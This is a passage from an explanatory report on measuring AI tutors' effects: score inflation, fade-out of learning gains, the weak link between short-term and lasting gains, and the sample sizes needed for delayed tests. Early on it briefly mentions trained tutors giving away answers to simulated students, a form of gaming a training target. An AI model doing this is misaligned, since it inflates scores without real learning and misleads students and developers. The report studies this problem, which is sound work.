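Whether scores keep their meaning depends largely on how much the tutor controls. A third-grade teacher decides what to cover each day, and so can drop a topic completely. The algorithm in Taipei could choose only the difficulty of problems within fixed modules, so it had little opportunity to neglect part of the course. Khanmigo mostly helps with exercises that someone else has assigned. A tutor that plans a student's whole year could reallocate time as freely as a teacher can, and could do so for every student who uses it.

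The trials with real students can't show how serious the problem is. In Taipei, Tennessee and the GRE study, researchers measured learning with tests that nobody had used to train the tutor. This makes the results more trustworthy, but they can't show what happens when a test becomes a training target. Researchers have seen trained tutors give away answers, but only to simulated students, and that doesn't show how much training would inflate a real student's exam score.

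Researchers could check for score inflation by testing a tutor before and after it is trained on a target test, measuring student gains each time on both that test and an audit test. They would need to compare how much each gain changes, because specialized tests usually show larger effects than broad ones even without inflation. Suppose the untrained tutor raises scores by 0.15 SD on the target test and 0.05 SD on the audit test. If the trained version raises them by 0.30 and 0.10 SD, both gains have doubled and there is no sign of inflation. If it raises them by 0.30 and 0.05 SD, all of the improvement from training is specific to the target test.

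## Do learning gains last?

An audit test can show that students really learned something, but not that they will still know it next year. In follow-up studies of education programs, most of the initial advantage has usually disappeared within two years. A developer who optimizes a tutor on a test given right after the lessons may therefore be rewarding it largely for learning that doesn't last.

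### Measuring what is left

Persistence is the share of a program's first effect that remains at a later test:

persistence = effect at the later test ÷ effect at the end of the program

*How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a program whose effect on math scores is 0.30 SD when it ends and 0.10 SD a year later. Its persistence is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%, and the other 67% is fade-out. This calculation requires both tests to measure the same skill. If the first covers fractions and the second covers geometry, the drop may only mean that knowing fractions didn't help with geometry.

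A developer should care about the size of the later effect, and use persistence mainly to forecast it. A tutor whose effect stays at 0.05 SD has a persistence of 100%, but its students end up with half the advantage of students whose tutor's effect fell from 0.30 to 0.10 SD.

The same fade-out can come about in two ways. In this example, the SD is 20 points on every test:

| | End of tutoring | A year later, if tutored students forget | A year later, if the others catch up |
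|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored students | 60 | 56 | 75 |
| Comparison group | 54 | 54 | 73 |
| Effect | 0.30 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |

Catch-up seems to be more common among young children. *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of Building Blocks, a preschool math curriculum, with 834 children in Buffalo and Boston. Children who had the curriculum finished preschool 0.63 SD ahead of the others. About 40% of that lead remained at the end of first grade, and almost none by fourth grade. Their math improved throughout, but the other children's improved faster.

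In a randomized trial, the comparison group shows how the treated children would have done without the program. If the two groups are level two years later, the treated children know no more than they would have known anyway. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) therefore reject the view that this is good news because nobody lost anything and the children who started behind caught up.

A program's measured effect can fade because its benefits spread to the comparison group, for example through classmates. Bailey, Watts and Hart doubt that this explains much fade-out. They cite a review of programs that raised children's IQ scores, in which the treated children's scores later fell and the comparison group's did not rise.

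### How much fades

*The Persistence of Teacher-Induced Learning* (Jacob, Lefgren and Sims, 2009) measured how long a good teacher's effect lasts, using records of elementary school students in North Carolina. It estimated each teacher's value-added from classes in other years, so that luck in one class could not affect both the teacher's rating and the students' results. About a quarter of the teacher's effect remained in math after one year, and about a fifth in reading. After two years, about a sixth remained.

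Their explanation divides what a test measures into long-term knowledge and short-term knowledge, which disappears by the next year. In the simplest version of their model:

persistence = share of long-term knowledge that students keep × share of the teacher's effect that is long-term

Jacob and colleagues estimate that students keep nearly all their long-term knowledge from one year to the next. A persistence of a quarter therefore means that about three-quarters of the difference between high-rated teachers and others is short-term. Some of that may be facts that students crammed and forgot. But cheating would look the same in these data, because it also raises scores for only one year, so low persistence can be partly a delayed sign of score inflation.

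This greatly changes what a series of good teachers could achieve. Jacob and colleagues cite an often repeated claim that five in a row could close the achievement gap between poor students and others, which assumes that nothing fades. Suppose each teacher adds 0.10 SD. With no fade-out, a student would be 0.50 SD ahead after five years. If a quarter of each teacher's effect is left after one year and a sixth from then on, the student would be ahead by:

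0.10 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 0.175 SD

Other researchers have estimated that 40% or more of a teacher's effect remains after a year. Jacob and colleagues suspect that even their own lower figure is too high. Students who get one good teacher may be more likely to get another, and the second teacher's effect would then be mistaken for a lasting effect of the first.

Randomized trials avoid that problem. Watts and colleagues combined 87 trials of programs for children and adolescents, ranging from preschools to reading lessons and drug prevention. The average effect was 0.30 SD at the end of the program, 0.21 SD six to twelve months later, and 0.07 SD after one to two years. Different trials contributed to each average, so the researchers also matched each effect with its own later value. For the first follow-up, their best prediction was:

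later effect = 0.06 + (0.46 × first effect)

An effect of 0.30 SD should shrink to about 0.20, and one of 0.15 SD, like that of the adaptive sequence in Taipei, to about 0.13. The smaller effect keeps a larger share of its original size only because the constant 0.06 makes up more of what remains. This constant is a later benefit that the first test did not predict, and Watts and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to new settings. Without it, the Taipei effect would shrink to about 0.07 SD. Both Taipei figures are rough guesses, since none of the trials tested a modern AI tutor.

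Under the formula, doubling the immediate effect from 0.15 to 0.30 SD would raise the predicted later effect by only about half, which is discouraging for a developer who hopes to improve lasting learning by raising immediate scores. But the formula compares different programs, so it can't show what would happen if one tutor improved.

Of 199 effects larger than 0.20 SD, only 37 had not shrunk a year later. Few of the features tested, which included the children's age, the length of the program and whether it involved parents, helped explain which effects lasted once the size of the initial effect was known.

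Gains in social and emotional skills, such as self-control, do not appear to last longer than academic gains, although one popular theory predicted they would. *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) compared the two across 86 trials with 56,662 participants. Six to twelve months after the programs ended, both kinds of effect had faded at similar rates. After one to two years, the effects on academic and other cognitive skills had, if anything, lasted slightly better. Hart, Botvin and colleagues (2026) later found the same tendency within a single large study, though the estimates for social and emotional skills were very uncertain.

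| Effect | Left after about one year | Left after about two years |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' effects on math scores | About 25% | About 17% |
| Teachers' effects on reading scores | About 20% | About 17% |
| All skills in the 86 trials | 45% | 18% |
| Cognitive skills in the single study | About 40% | About 30% |
| Social and emotional skills in the single study | About 20% | About 20% |

### Why the advantage shrinks

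Some fade-out comes from the way researchers calculate effect sizes. Students' knowledge varies more as they get older, so the standard deviation (SD) grows, and the same amount of extra knowledge gives a smaller effect size. If a child is 2 points ahead when the SD is 10, the advantage is 0.20 SD. If the child is still 2 points ahead when the SD has grown to 12, the advantage is 0.17 SD.

*Knowledge, Tests, and Fadeout in Educational Interventions* (Cascio and Staiger, 2012) estimates that the variance of students' knowledge grows by 37–56% between the end of kindergarten and the end of high school, so the SD grows by 17–25%. Because effect sizes are measured in SDs, the effect size of a small kindergarten class would fall by 12–17% by eighth grade even if its effect on knowledge were permanent. That error is noticeable, but it is much smaller than the decline seen in most programs, which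 typically lose more than half their effect within a few years.

Forgetting is the most obvious real cause, and it explains part of the Building Blocks result. When researchers followed children's answers to individual test questions, the extra forgetting among treated children was about a quarter the size of the fade-out over the next year. That estimate leaves out anything children forgot and then relearned, so forgetting may explain more of the fade-out.

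Much of the rest of the fadeout may happen because other children learn the same skills in school anyway. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions*, argue that a program has lasting effects on skills only if it teaches skills that can be changed, matter for later success, and are unlikely to develop without the program. Early counting and letter recognition meet the first two conditions but usually fail the third, because most children learn them soon after starting school.

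Human tutoring can fail in the same way. In one program, tutors gave first graders a lot of practice at fast arithmetic. Two years after the program ended, children who hadn't been tutored had fully caught up on the same arithmetic test. An AI tutor that teaches students next month's algebra could produce a large immediate gain that disappears once the class reaches the topic.

Some evidence goes against a simple version of this theory. If catch-up were the main cause, effects should fade faster on skills that almost everyone eventually masters, such as naming letters, than on open-ended ones, such as vocabulary. *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts* (Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues, 2024) found no such difference after six to twelve months. In some of its analyses, effects on the skills that almost everyone masters lasted slightly better.

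Later schooling may also fail to build on an early advantage. If children arrive in kindergarten able to add and the teacher spends the year on counting, they have little chance to get further ahead. But good schooling afterward does not reliably preserve the advantage. Bailey, Watts and Hart describe a study in which the effects of Head Start, the American preschool program for poor families, lasted better among children who went on to better-funded schools. They also describe an experiment that randomly assigned children to classrooms over several years, in which the benefit of an effective teacher faded just as much for children who had another effective teacher the next year.

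One reason gains fade may be that good teachers help the students who are behind. Parents and schools usually want this, but it closes the gap that an earlier program opened between its students and others. An AI tutor that stays with a student for several years could avoid teaching the same material twice and could return to old topics before the student forgets them. Researchers have not yet shown that this makes gains last for years.

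### Faded scores and adult lives

A learning gain that fades can still be valuable, since some programs have improved adults' lives after their effects on test scores had shrunk or vanished. The best-known experiment took place in Tennessee in the late 1980s, when the state randomly assigned 11,571 children and their teachers to small or regular classes between kindergarten and third grade. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and colleagues (2011) later linked the children to tax records. Those from small classes were more likely to have gone to college, though the estimated effect on their earnings was too imprecise to show whether there was one.

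The researchers also compared kindergarten classes of different quality, which they judged by how well a child's classmates scored at the end of the year. Children in better classes scored higher at first. Their advantage on tests faded in later grades, yet they earned more as adults. The effects on behavior, such as effort and participation in class, lasted longer and may partly explain the higher earnings.

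*The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) compared children who won and lost admission lotteries for Boston's public preschools. Preschool made children more likely to finish high school and attend college, and less likely to be incarcerated as juveniles, but it had no detectable effect on state test scores. Children first take those tests years after preschool, so an early advantage may have faded before anyone measured it. It is also possible that preschool mostly helped children in ways that academic tests don't measure.

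Early gains can also reverse. In a trial of Tennessee's state preschool program, children who attended scored higher than the comparison group at the end of preschool but lower by second grade. The same research team later found that they also had lower state test scores and more disciplinary problems in sixth grade. A growing SD can't explain this, because dividing by a larger number makes a positive effect smaller but never negative. Ordinary catch-up can't explain it either, because it would leave the two groups level.

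Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, analyzed 29 programs that researchers had followed into adulthood. Average effects on skills faded, and the average effect on adult outcomes was 0.04 to 0.11 SD, depending on how the results were combined. This was close to what remained one to two years after the programs ended. Many benefits that seem to vanish and return may therefore have persisted all along, but been too small for most studies to detect. Even an effect of 0.05 SD can matter, since in these programs it was equivalent to about 3 more students in every 100 going to college.

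Immediate gains predicted adult outcomes poorly in this sample. Programs with an extra 0.10 SD of gains at the end had adult outcomes only about 0.013 SD higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Excluding Perry Preschool, a famous 1960s program with very large effects, weakened the link further. Results after one to two years predicted adult outcomes much better, but they were available for only 13 programs. Only eight programs had skills measured in the same way at both times, and the result for those is again very uncertain.

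A brief gain can also have lasting effects if it comes at the right time. Bailey and colleagues' 2017 review gives the example of preparing for the SAT, an American college admissions test. A student may forget the material within months, but by then the score may have won them a place at a better college. AI tutors could easily help in this way. But society would benefit less than the student, because someone else may have lost the place.

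Developers therefore can't dismiss a gain because it fades, but they have little reason to assume that a faded gain will bring later benefits. The children in Tennessee's small classes and Boston's preschools spent months or years with teachers and classmates, who may have changed the children's habits, confidence and friendships as well as their scores. A chatbot that helps with algebra homework has far fewer ways to affect the later life of a student who forgets the algebra.

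### Follow-up tests of AI tutoring

Hardly any research on AI tutors is long enough to measure fade-out. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review, searched more than 800 papers in a Stanford database as of October 2025. Only 20 provided strong evidence of cause and effect, and none of those measured effects on students in American schools. Most of the research focused on short-term outcomes, and some experiments lasted 20 minutes. Students usually did better work while they had AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it.

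Researchers have published much more since then, and by mid-2026 Stanford SCALE listed 166 entries under randomized trials in the same database. Many concern writing feedback, programming aids or help for teachers, so the number of tutoring trials is much smaller. Delayed tests are still rare, and the one in the small Khanmigo experiment in Tennessee came after only a week and was inconclusive.

There is better evidence that unsupervised AI use can harm retention. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines records from a math learning platform between 2020 and 2025. As generative AI spread, students began to finish AI-solvable problems faster, but only when unsupervised. The paper also analyzes 6,698 answers to randomly chosen questions on material students had already studied, all from supervised sessions where they could not use AI. Students remembered less when AI had been available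 while they were studying.

The later questions were supervised, so students could not have used AI to hide what they had forgotten. But the platform randomly chose the questions, not which students had access to AI, so other changes over those five years could have contributed. Students could also use any AI they liked, so the result is weak evidence about a tutor that refuses to give answers.

*Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) studied a tool designed to make students think. In a university statistics course, 89 students first tried to answer questions on material they had not yet been taught, a method called pretesting. An AI withheld the solutions and asked follow-up questions when their reasoning was unclear. The students then had ordinary instruction and took a 14-question test.

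For the next seven weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of practice with the AI, with the same number of sessions. At the end of the semester, all of them took a second test of the same kind:

| Practice with the AI | Students | Average final score, adjusted for first test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions adapted to earlier answers, with feedback | 27 | 78 |
| A fixed set of questions, without feedback | 28 | 75 |
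| Students asked the AI whatever they liked | 34 | 67 |

The first group beat the third by 11 points, or 0.92 SD. The other differences could have been due to chance. The result fits a large body of older research in which students remember more when they have to recall material at intervals than when they study it again. It also suggests that students may learn less from an AI tutor if they are left to decide how to use it.

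However, the experiment can't answer the question in its title. Every student had the AI pretesting, and without a comparison group we can't tell how large its initial effect was or how much of it lasted. The students also kept practicing, so their final scores reflect new learning as well as memory.

The measured difference between the groups may also be larger than the true one. Akgun and Toker left out students who had incomplete data or did not follow the procedures, and the group with the least demanding practice ended up the largest. If less diligent students were more likely to drop out of the other two groups, those groups would look better than they should.

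Students' scores on the first test did not significantly predict how they did at the end of the semester. This may be mostly noise, since the study had only 89 students and each test had only 14 questions. But if a larger study found the same result, it would be a serious problem for anyone who judges learning by a test at the end of the lesson.

Human tutoring gives some reason for optimism about older students. Jonathan Guryan, Jens Ludwig and colleagues (2023) ran two randomized trials of daily math tutoring over a school year in Chicago high schools. They found that tutoring raised participants' test scores by 0.18 to 0.40 SD and that the benefits continued into later years. By contrast, the first graders who practiced fast arithmetic lost their whole advantage within two years. The programs differed in the students' ages, the amount of tutoring and what the tutors taught, so it is hard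 to tell which of these made the gains last, or which program an AI tutor's effects would resemble.

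## Does the best short-term result identify the best teacher?

A developer can correctly rank two tutors from an immediate test even if students later forget most of what they learned, provided that they forget the same share with both tutors. The ranking becomes unreliable when one tutor's gains fade faster than the other's.

Suppose tutor A raises scores by 0.30 SD on an immediate test and tutor B raises them by 0.20 SD. This table shows what remains a year later under two assumptions:

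| | Immediate gain | A year later, if both keep 40% | A year later, if A keeps 20% and B keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 0.30 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.06 SD |
| Tutor B | 0.20 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.12 SD |

A is still ahead if both tutors' gains fade equally. In the unequal case, however, B's students have kept twice as much as A's, so a developer who relied on the immediate test has chosen the wrong tutor. A's immediate gain is 1.5 times B's, so B comes out ahead whenever its students keep more than 1.5 times the share of their gain that A's students keep. Average rates of fade-out don't help the developer choose, because the choice depends on how much the rate differs between tutors.

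### What a weak link costs

Suppose a company has 20 versions of a tutor, and their short-term gains have a correlation of 0.4 with their lasting effects. If both follow a bell curve, the version with the best short-term result will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean (the spread here is among tutors, not students). Its expected advantage in lasting effect is smaller:

0.4 × 1.87 = 0.75 standard deviations

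A company that could choose directly on lasting effects would get the full 1.87. Choosing on the short-term result gets 40% of that gain, and in general the share equals the correlation. If the tutors' lasting effects have a spread of 0.05 SD in students' scores, choosing on the short-term result raises lasting scores by about 0.04 SD more than an average tutor would, compared with 0.09 SD when choosing on lasting effects.

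This still beats picking a version at random, which on average would gain nothing. But about one time in five, the winner would produce less lasting learning than the average version. If the correlation were zero, the short-term test would be a waste of money, and if it were negative, the company would do better to pick at random.

Researchers do not appear to have measured this correlation for AI tutors. They have found correlations from slightly below zero to almost 0.9 for human teachers.

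### Calculus professors at the Air Force Academy

The most worrying result comes from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its required courses. Carrell and West used this random assignment to compare calculus professors in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010). All introductory calculus professors there follow the same syllabus and give the same exams. They also split the grading by question, with one professor marking the first question for all students and another marking the second, so a generous grader can't make one class look good. Students must then take courses that build on calculus, including physics and several kinds of engineering.

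Carrell and West could therefore estimate each calculus professor's effect on students' calculus scores and on their scores in later courses. For either effect, a professor one standard deviation above average raised scores by about 0.05 SD. But professors who ranked higher for calculus scores tended to rank lower for later courses, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.68. The professor who ranked last for later courses ranked seventh for calculus scores and sixth in student ratings. Student ratings generally rose with a professor's effect on calculus scores and fell with the effect on later ones.

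Students of professors with more than three years' experience tended to score lower in the current course and higher in later ones. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may keep closely to the material on the exam, which all the professors see in advance, while experienced ones teach more broadly. They also offer a more cynical explanation, that students with disappointing calculus grades work harder afterward to make up for them.

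The figure of −0.68 makes the reversal look much firmer than it is. Carrell and West also estimated how the two effects vary together across all professors. That estimate implies a correlation of only about −0.15 and is too imprecise to rule out a strong positive correlation.

The much larger negative figure probably comes largely from the statistical model. When a class does well both in calculus and later, the model mostly attributes this to the class rather than its professor. It therefore distinguishes professors mainly by the cases where the two results diverge, which pushes the two estimates for each professor in opposite directions. The findings about experience and student ratings use these same estimates, so they don't independently confirm the reversal. The data give no sign that professors who raised calculus scores also helped students later, but they don't establish that those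 professors did harm.

Later studies support one part of the result more than the other. At Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to professors at random, Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari (2014) found that professors whose students did better in later courses received worse ratings. This matches Carrell and West's finding about student ratings.

*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Michael Insler, Alexander McQuoid and colleagues, 2021), a study of the US Naval Academy, is less favorable to their claim about exam scores. It found that instructors who raised scores on a common final exam also improved students' results in the next course, while instructors who gave generous grades on work they marked themselves made those later results worse. The Air Force estimate is so imprecise that the two academies' results may not conflict. Together they suggest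 that a shared exam is a safer guide to good teaching than ratings or an instructor's own grades.

### Separating the gains that last

If some teachers produce gains that disappear within a year, a school could rate them by the part that doesn't. Gilraine and Pope (2020), in *Making Teaching Last*, do this by splitting a teacher's value-added in two. They start, as usual, from how far students score above or below what their records predict:

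this year's result = lasting effect + passing effect + luck

next year's result = lasting effect + next teacher's effect + luck

The second equation leaves out the passing effect because that effect is, by definition, whatever has gone by the following year. If students do not get systematically better or worse teachers the next year, the next teacher's effect averages out. Researchers can then estimate the lasting effect, or long-run value-added, by using next year's scores in place of this year's in the ordinary method. Subtracting it from standard value-added leaves the passing effect. If a teacher's students score 0.20 SD above expectations this year and 0.08 SD above next year, the lasting effect is 0.08 SD and the passing effect is 0.12 SD, before any allowance for luck.

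Gilraine and Pope applied this to about 550,000 students and 13,000 teachers in grades 3 to 5 of a large urban district. In math, the spread was 0.193 SD for teachers' lasting effects and 0.235 SD for their passing effects. Squaring these gives variances of 0.037 and 0.055, so lasting effects account for about 40% of the total variance and passing effects for about 60%.

The exact split depends on the method. When Gilraine and Pope adjust for which teacher each student had the following year, their estimates imply the lasting share is less than a quarter. That adjustment may overcorrect, since it can also remove real differences between schools.

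The correlation between standard and long-run value-added was 0.52. By the reasoning above, a district that chose teachers by standard value-added would get only about half the lasting gain available. The lasting and temporary effects had a slight negative correlation of −0.16, which could mean that teachers trade one kind of learning for the other.

The researchers then followed students' test scores for several more years. The table shows how much of each rated effect appeared in those scores:

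| Teacher's rating | Same year | One year later | Two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard value-added | 99% | 34% | 22% | 17% |
| Long-run value-added | 98% | 99% | 67% | 51% |
| Passing effect | 101% | −2% | −3% | −3% |

The first two columns mostly confirm that the method works as intended, because the ratings are defined by what happens in those years. The later columns are more informative. Even the "lasting" effect loses a third of its size after two years and about half after four, which is still much better than standard value-added.

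The difference also showed up in high school. These are the estimated effects of having, for one year of elementary school, a teacher who was one standard deviation higher on each rating:

| Outcome in high school | Standard | Long-run | Passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of graduating, in percentage points | +0.3 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| SAT score, in points | +5 | +9 | −2 |
| Days absent | −1% | −3% | +1% |

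The small harm from passing effects largely disappears after accounting for each teacher's long-run value-added. Teachers with large passing effects tend to be a little worse at producing learning that lasts, but they do not seem to damage their students' prospects.

### A better rating that is harder to measure

The sorting of students among teachers seems to affect long-run value-added slightly more than standard value-added. In Gilraine and Pope's data, students whose older records predicted higher scores tended to have teachers with higher long-run value-added, but were no more likely to have teachers with large temporary effects.

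As a further check, the researchers looked at how results for entire grades of students changed when teachers arrived or left. The estimated effect of long-run value-added on graduation hardly changed, at 0.65 percentage points. But the effect on SAT scores fell from almost 10 points to 2.5, and the effect on the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, fell from more than 10 points to less than 2 and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the apparent benefit for test scores may therefore have come from the students rather than their teachers.

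Gilraine and Pope also simulated a policy of replacing the lowest-rated 5% of teachers with average ones. About 70% of the teachers whom a district would dismiss under standard value-added would keep their jobs under long-run value-added. For each class that got a new teacher, the policy would produce this many extra high school graduates:

| What the district knows | Standard value-added | Long-run value-added |
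|---|---|---|
| Teachers' true effects, first year | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Estimates from three years of data, first year | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| The same estimates, total over ten years | 1.0 | 1.2 |

With perfect information, the long-run rating more than doubles the benefit. With realistic data, it increases the benefit by about two-thirds in the first year but by only a fifth over ten years. Long-run ratings are noisier and change more from year to year, so a teacher who rates badly now is more likely to improve later. The district also has to wait an extra year for the first rating. A developer who switched from an immediate test to a delayed one would face the same trade-off, because a measure closer to the real goal can lose much of its advantage if it is less reliable.

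A later version (Gilraine and Pope, 2021) drops short-run value-added from the title and abstract. It still claims that long-run value-added makes such policies twice as effective. In the 2020 draft, that held only if the district knew teachers' true effects.

### Adult earnings

Standard value-added does predict some of students' later outcomes. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked the school records of more than a million children to tax records. Students who had teachers with higher value-added were more likely to go to college and earned more as young adults. *How to Measure a Teacher*, by Backes, Cowan and colleagues, puts the effect on college enrollment at 0.8 percentage points for a teacher one standard deviation better than average. Chetty and colleagues estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise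 a class's lifetime earnings by about $250,000 in present value.

This is good evidence against ignoring short-term gains, but it doesn't show the teacher with the largest gain is the best. Even if the correlation were only 0.4 or 0.5, students of highly rated teachers would still do better on average, and a study of a million children could easily detect the difference. In their own summary of the research, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2021) recommend value-added as one useful input among several.

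Jesse Rothstein's objections about sorting also apply to the long-term results. Rothstein reproduced those results with data from North Carolina, but reported in the 2017 comment that they changed depending on which student characteristics the analysis included and could not support strong conclusions. Parents who get their child into a good teacher's class may also save for college or help with applications, so sorting could exaggerate a teacher's estimated effect on adult life even if it barely affects scores on a test in May.

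### University admission in Greece

The best evidence that short-term results can identify the right teachers comes from Greece, where schools must assign students to classes alphabetically by surname. *Alternative Measures of Teachers' Value Added and Impact on Short and Long-Term* (Lavy and Megalokonomou, 2024) estimated teachers' value-added from exam scores at 21 high schools there, then calculated two long-run versions, one from students' university admission scores and one from how selective their degree programs were.

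Exam-based value-added ratings correlated at 0.77 and 0.88 with the two long-run ratings. A school that chose teachers by their exam-based ratings would therefore get more than three-quarters of the available gain in either long-run outcome. When the researchers used all the ratings together to predict students' later success, the exam-based ratings were at least as useful as the long-run ones, and more precise.

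However, the long-run outcomes depend heavily on the same exams. National exam results make up 70% of a Greek student's admission score, which determines the degree programs the student can enter. One would therefore expect a high correlation even if students forget most of the material over the summer. Lavy and Megalokonomou would have needed results from after admission, such as first-year university grades, to find out whether good teachers' students had kept more of what they learned.

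As with the SAT, a good result can be valuable even if the student soon forgets the material, so the developer of an exam-preparation tutor could reasonably choose between versions by exam scores. The Greek correlations are much less relevant to a tutor meant to prepare a 12-year-old for next year's algebra.

### Rereading, self-testing and mixed practice

Memory experiments help explain why gains from some kinds of teaching fade faster than gains from others. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had college students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down everything they could remember, without feedback. Five minutes later, students recalled 81% of the ideas in a passage they had reread and 75% in one they had tested themselves on. After a week, they recalled 42% with rereading and 56% with self-testing.

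In a second experiment, the students had four study periods, and the reversal was larger:

| Four study periods | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after a week | Second result as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 83% | 40% | 48% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 71% | 61% | 86% |

This closely resembles the example of tutors A and B, with rereading as the method that gives better results at first. The students who only read were also the most confident that they would remember the passage, much as students in the Harvard physics lectures felt they had learned more.

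The psychologist Doug Rohrer has found similar reversals in math. In a small experiment with Kelli Taylor, published in 2007, college students learned to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. Some practiced one type at a time, while others practiced all four in mixed order. During practice, the one-at-a-time group got 89% of problems right, compared with 60% for the mixed group. On a test a week later, the one-at-a-time group scored 20% and the mixed group scored 63%.

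Practicing one type at a time is easier because students know which formula to use before they read the problem. On a test they have to choose the formula themselves, which only mixed practice had taught them to do. A tutor that always follows a mistake with a nearly identical problem could therefore score well on next-item correctness, which Khan Academy uses to compare versions of Khanmigo, without teaching students to recognize that kind of problem later.

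Mixed practice has also worked in ordinary classrooms. Rohrer, Robert Dedrick and colleagues (2020) ran a trial in which 54 seventh-grade math classes worked through the same problems over several months, in either mixed or grouped order. On a surprise test a month later, the mixed-practice classes averaged 61% and the others 38%. The mixed assignments probably took longer, which may account for some of the difference.

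An earlier classroom experiment suggests that a short-term test need not be misleading. Rohrer, Dedrick and Sandra Stershic (2015) tested seventh graders either one day or 30 days after a review lesson:

| Type of practice | One day later | 30 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 80% | 74% |
| Grouped by type | 64% | 42% |

Mixed practice had a clear advantage after one day, and that advantage doubled over the month. A developer could have chosen the right method from the next day's test, but not from students' accuracy during practice.

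These experiments also suggest that an immediate test is least reliable for choosing between ways of teaching, which is often the most important decision a developer makes. If two versions of a tutor differ only in how clearly they explain fractions, students probably forget at similar rates, so the version with the higher immediate score is likely to be better later as well. The rates are much more likely to differ between a tutor that mostly explains and one that mostly asks students to recall.

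### Three right answers in a row

Many learning platforms let students move on once they have shown "mastery", often by answering several questions in a row correctly. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a rule helps students remember more. More than 6,000 middle school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used a math platform called NUMI for one class period. Each student was randomly assigned to one of two topics, with or without a requirement to get three answers in a row right before moving on, and with or without an AI tutor to help with mistakes. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution instead.

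About a week later, the students took a four-question test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practiced and two on the other. Their scores on the unpracticed topic show how well they would have done without practice.

When students had no AI tutor, the mastery rule raised the share who got three in a row right on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, and students spent almost seven more minutes on that exercise. A company that judged the two versions of NUMI by how many students reached mastery would therefore have seen a large improvement, even though the rule had almost no effect on the test a week later.

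The practice records suggest why. On average, the rule led students to complete 4.6 more questions but get only 1.2 more right, so roughly three-quarters of the extra answers were wrong. Some students probably kept trying until they had a lucky run or recognized the pattern of the questions. Oreopoulos and colleagues could not tell how many students did this and how many understood the material but forgot it within the week.

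The AI tutor, by contrast, slowed students down, and they completed fewer questions. But among students under the mastery rule, it raised the chance of getting the next question right after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. A week later, 40.2% of students who had both the rule and the tutor correctly answered the test question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those who had only the rule. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but there was no such difference on the matching question from the unpracticed topic, as one would expect if the tutor had helped.

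A developer's decision would therefore have depended on which practice measure they used. A developer who counted completed questions would have favored removing the AI tutor, and one who counted students who reached mastery would have favored the rule even without the tutor. Accuracy after a mistake favored the tutor and was the only one of these measures that agreed with the later test. But it is somewhat unreliable, because the tutor also affected which students made mistakes.

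One class period and four test questions are not enough to show that mastery rules never help. Students might retain more if they had to meet the standard over months of lessons, or on several types of question. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that platforms check again after a delay before declaring that a student has mastered a topic.

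## Targets that could replace the immediate test gain

Developers could also compare versions of the tutor by what students can do weeks or months later, or by habits such as persistence that ordinary tests barely measure. These targets are closer to what parents and schools want, but they take longer to measure, and a tutor could learn to exploit them too.

### A later test on unfamiliar problems

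The most direct replacement is a delayed, unassisted transfer test. Students might use a tutor for a month, stop, and take the test three months later. Solutions the tutor gave them would help little on different problems, and they would have had time to forget crammed facts.

The main cost is the number of students. To compare two groups of equal size, a developer needs roughly:

students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)²

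The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For an effect of 0.10 SD, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 students in each group. If half the effect has faded by the time of the test, the developer needs four times as many:

| Effect at the time of the test | Students per group | If earlier scores explain half the variation |
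|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 200 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 780 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,270 | 3,140 |
| 0.025 SD | 25,100 | 12,500 |

The last column shows how much a good pre-test helps. Even with one, the effect is smaller on a broad delayed test, both because the test is broader and because it comes later. A tutor that raises scores by 0.20 SD on a narrow immediate test might raise them by 0.10 SD on a broader one, and by 0.05 SD on the broader one after three months. The last row matters most to a developer choosing between two decent versions, because the difference between them is usually smaller than the effect of either.

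These figures also assume that the developer assigns students individually and that all of them take the test. Classmates tend to have similar scores, so a trial that assigns whole classes needs more students. If classes have 25 students and a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, the trial needs about 3.4 times as many students. If one student in five misses the delayed test, the developer must start with about 7,840 students per group to finish with 6,270.

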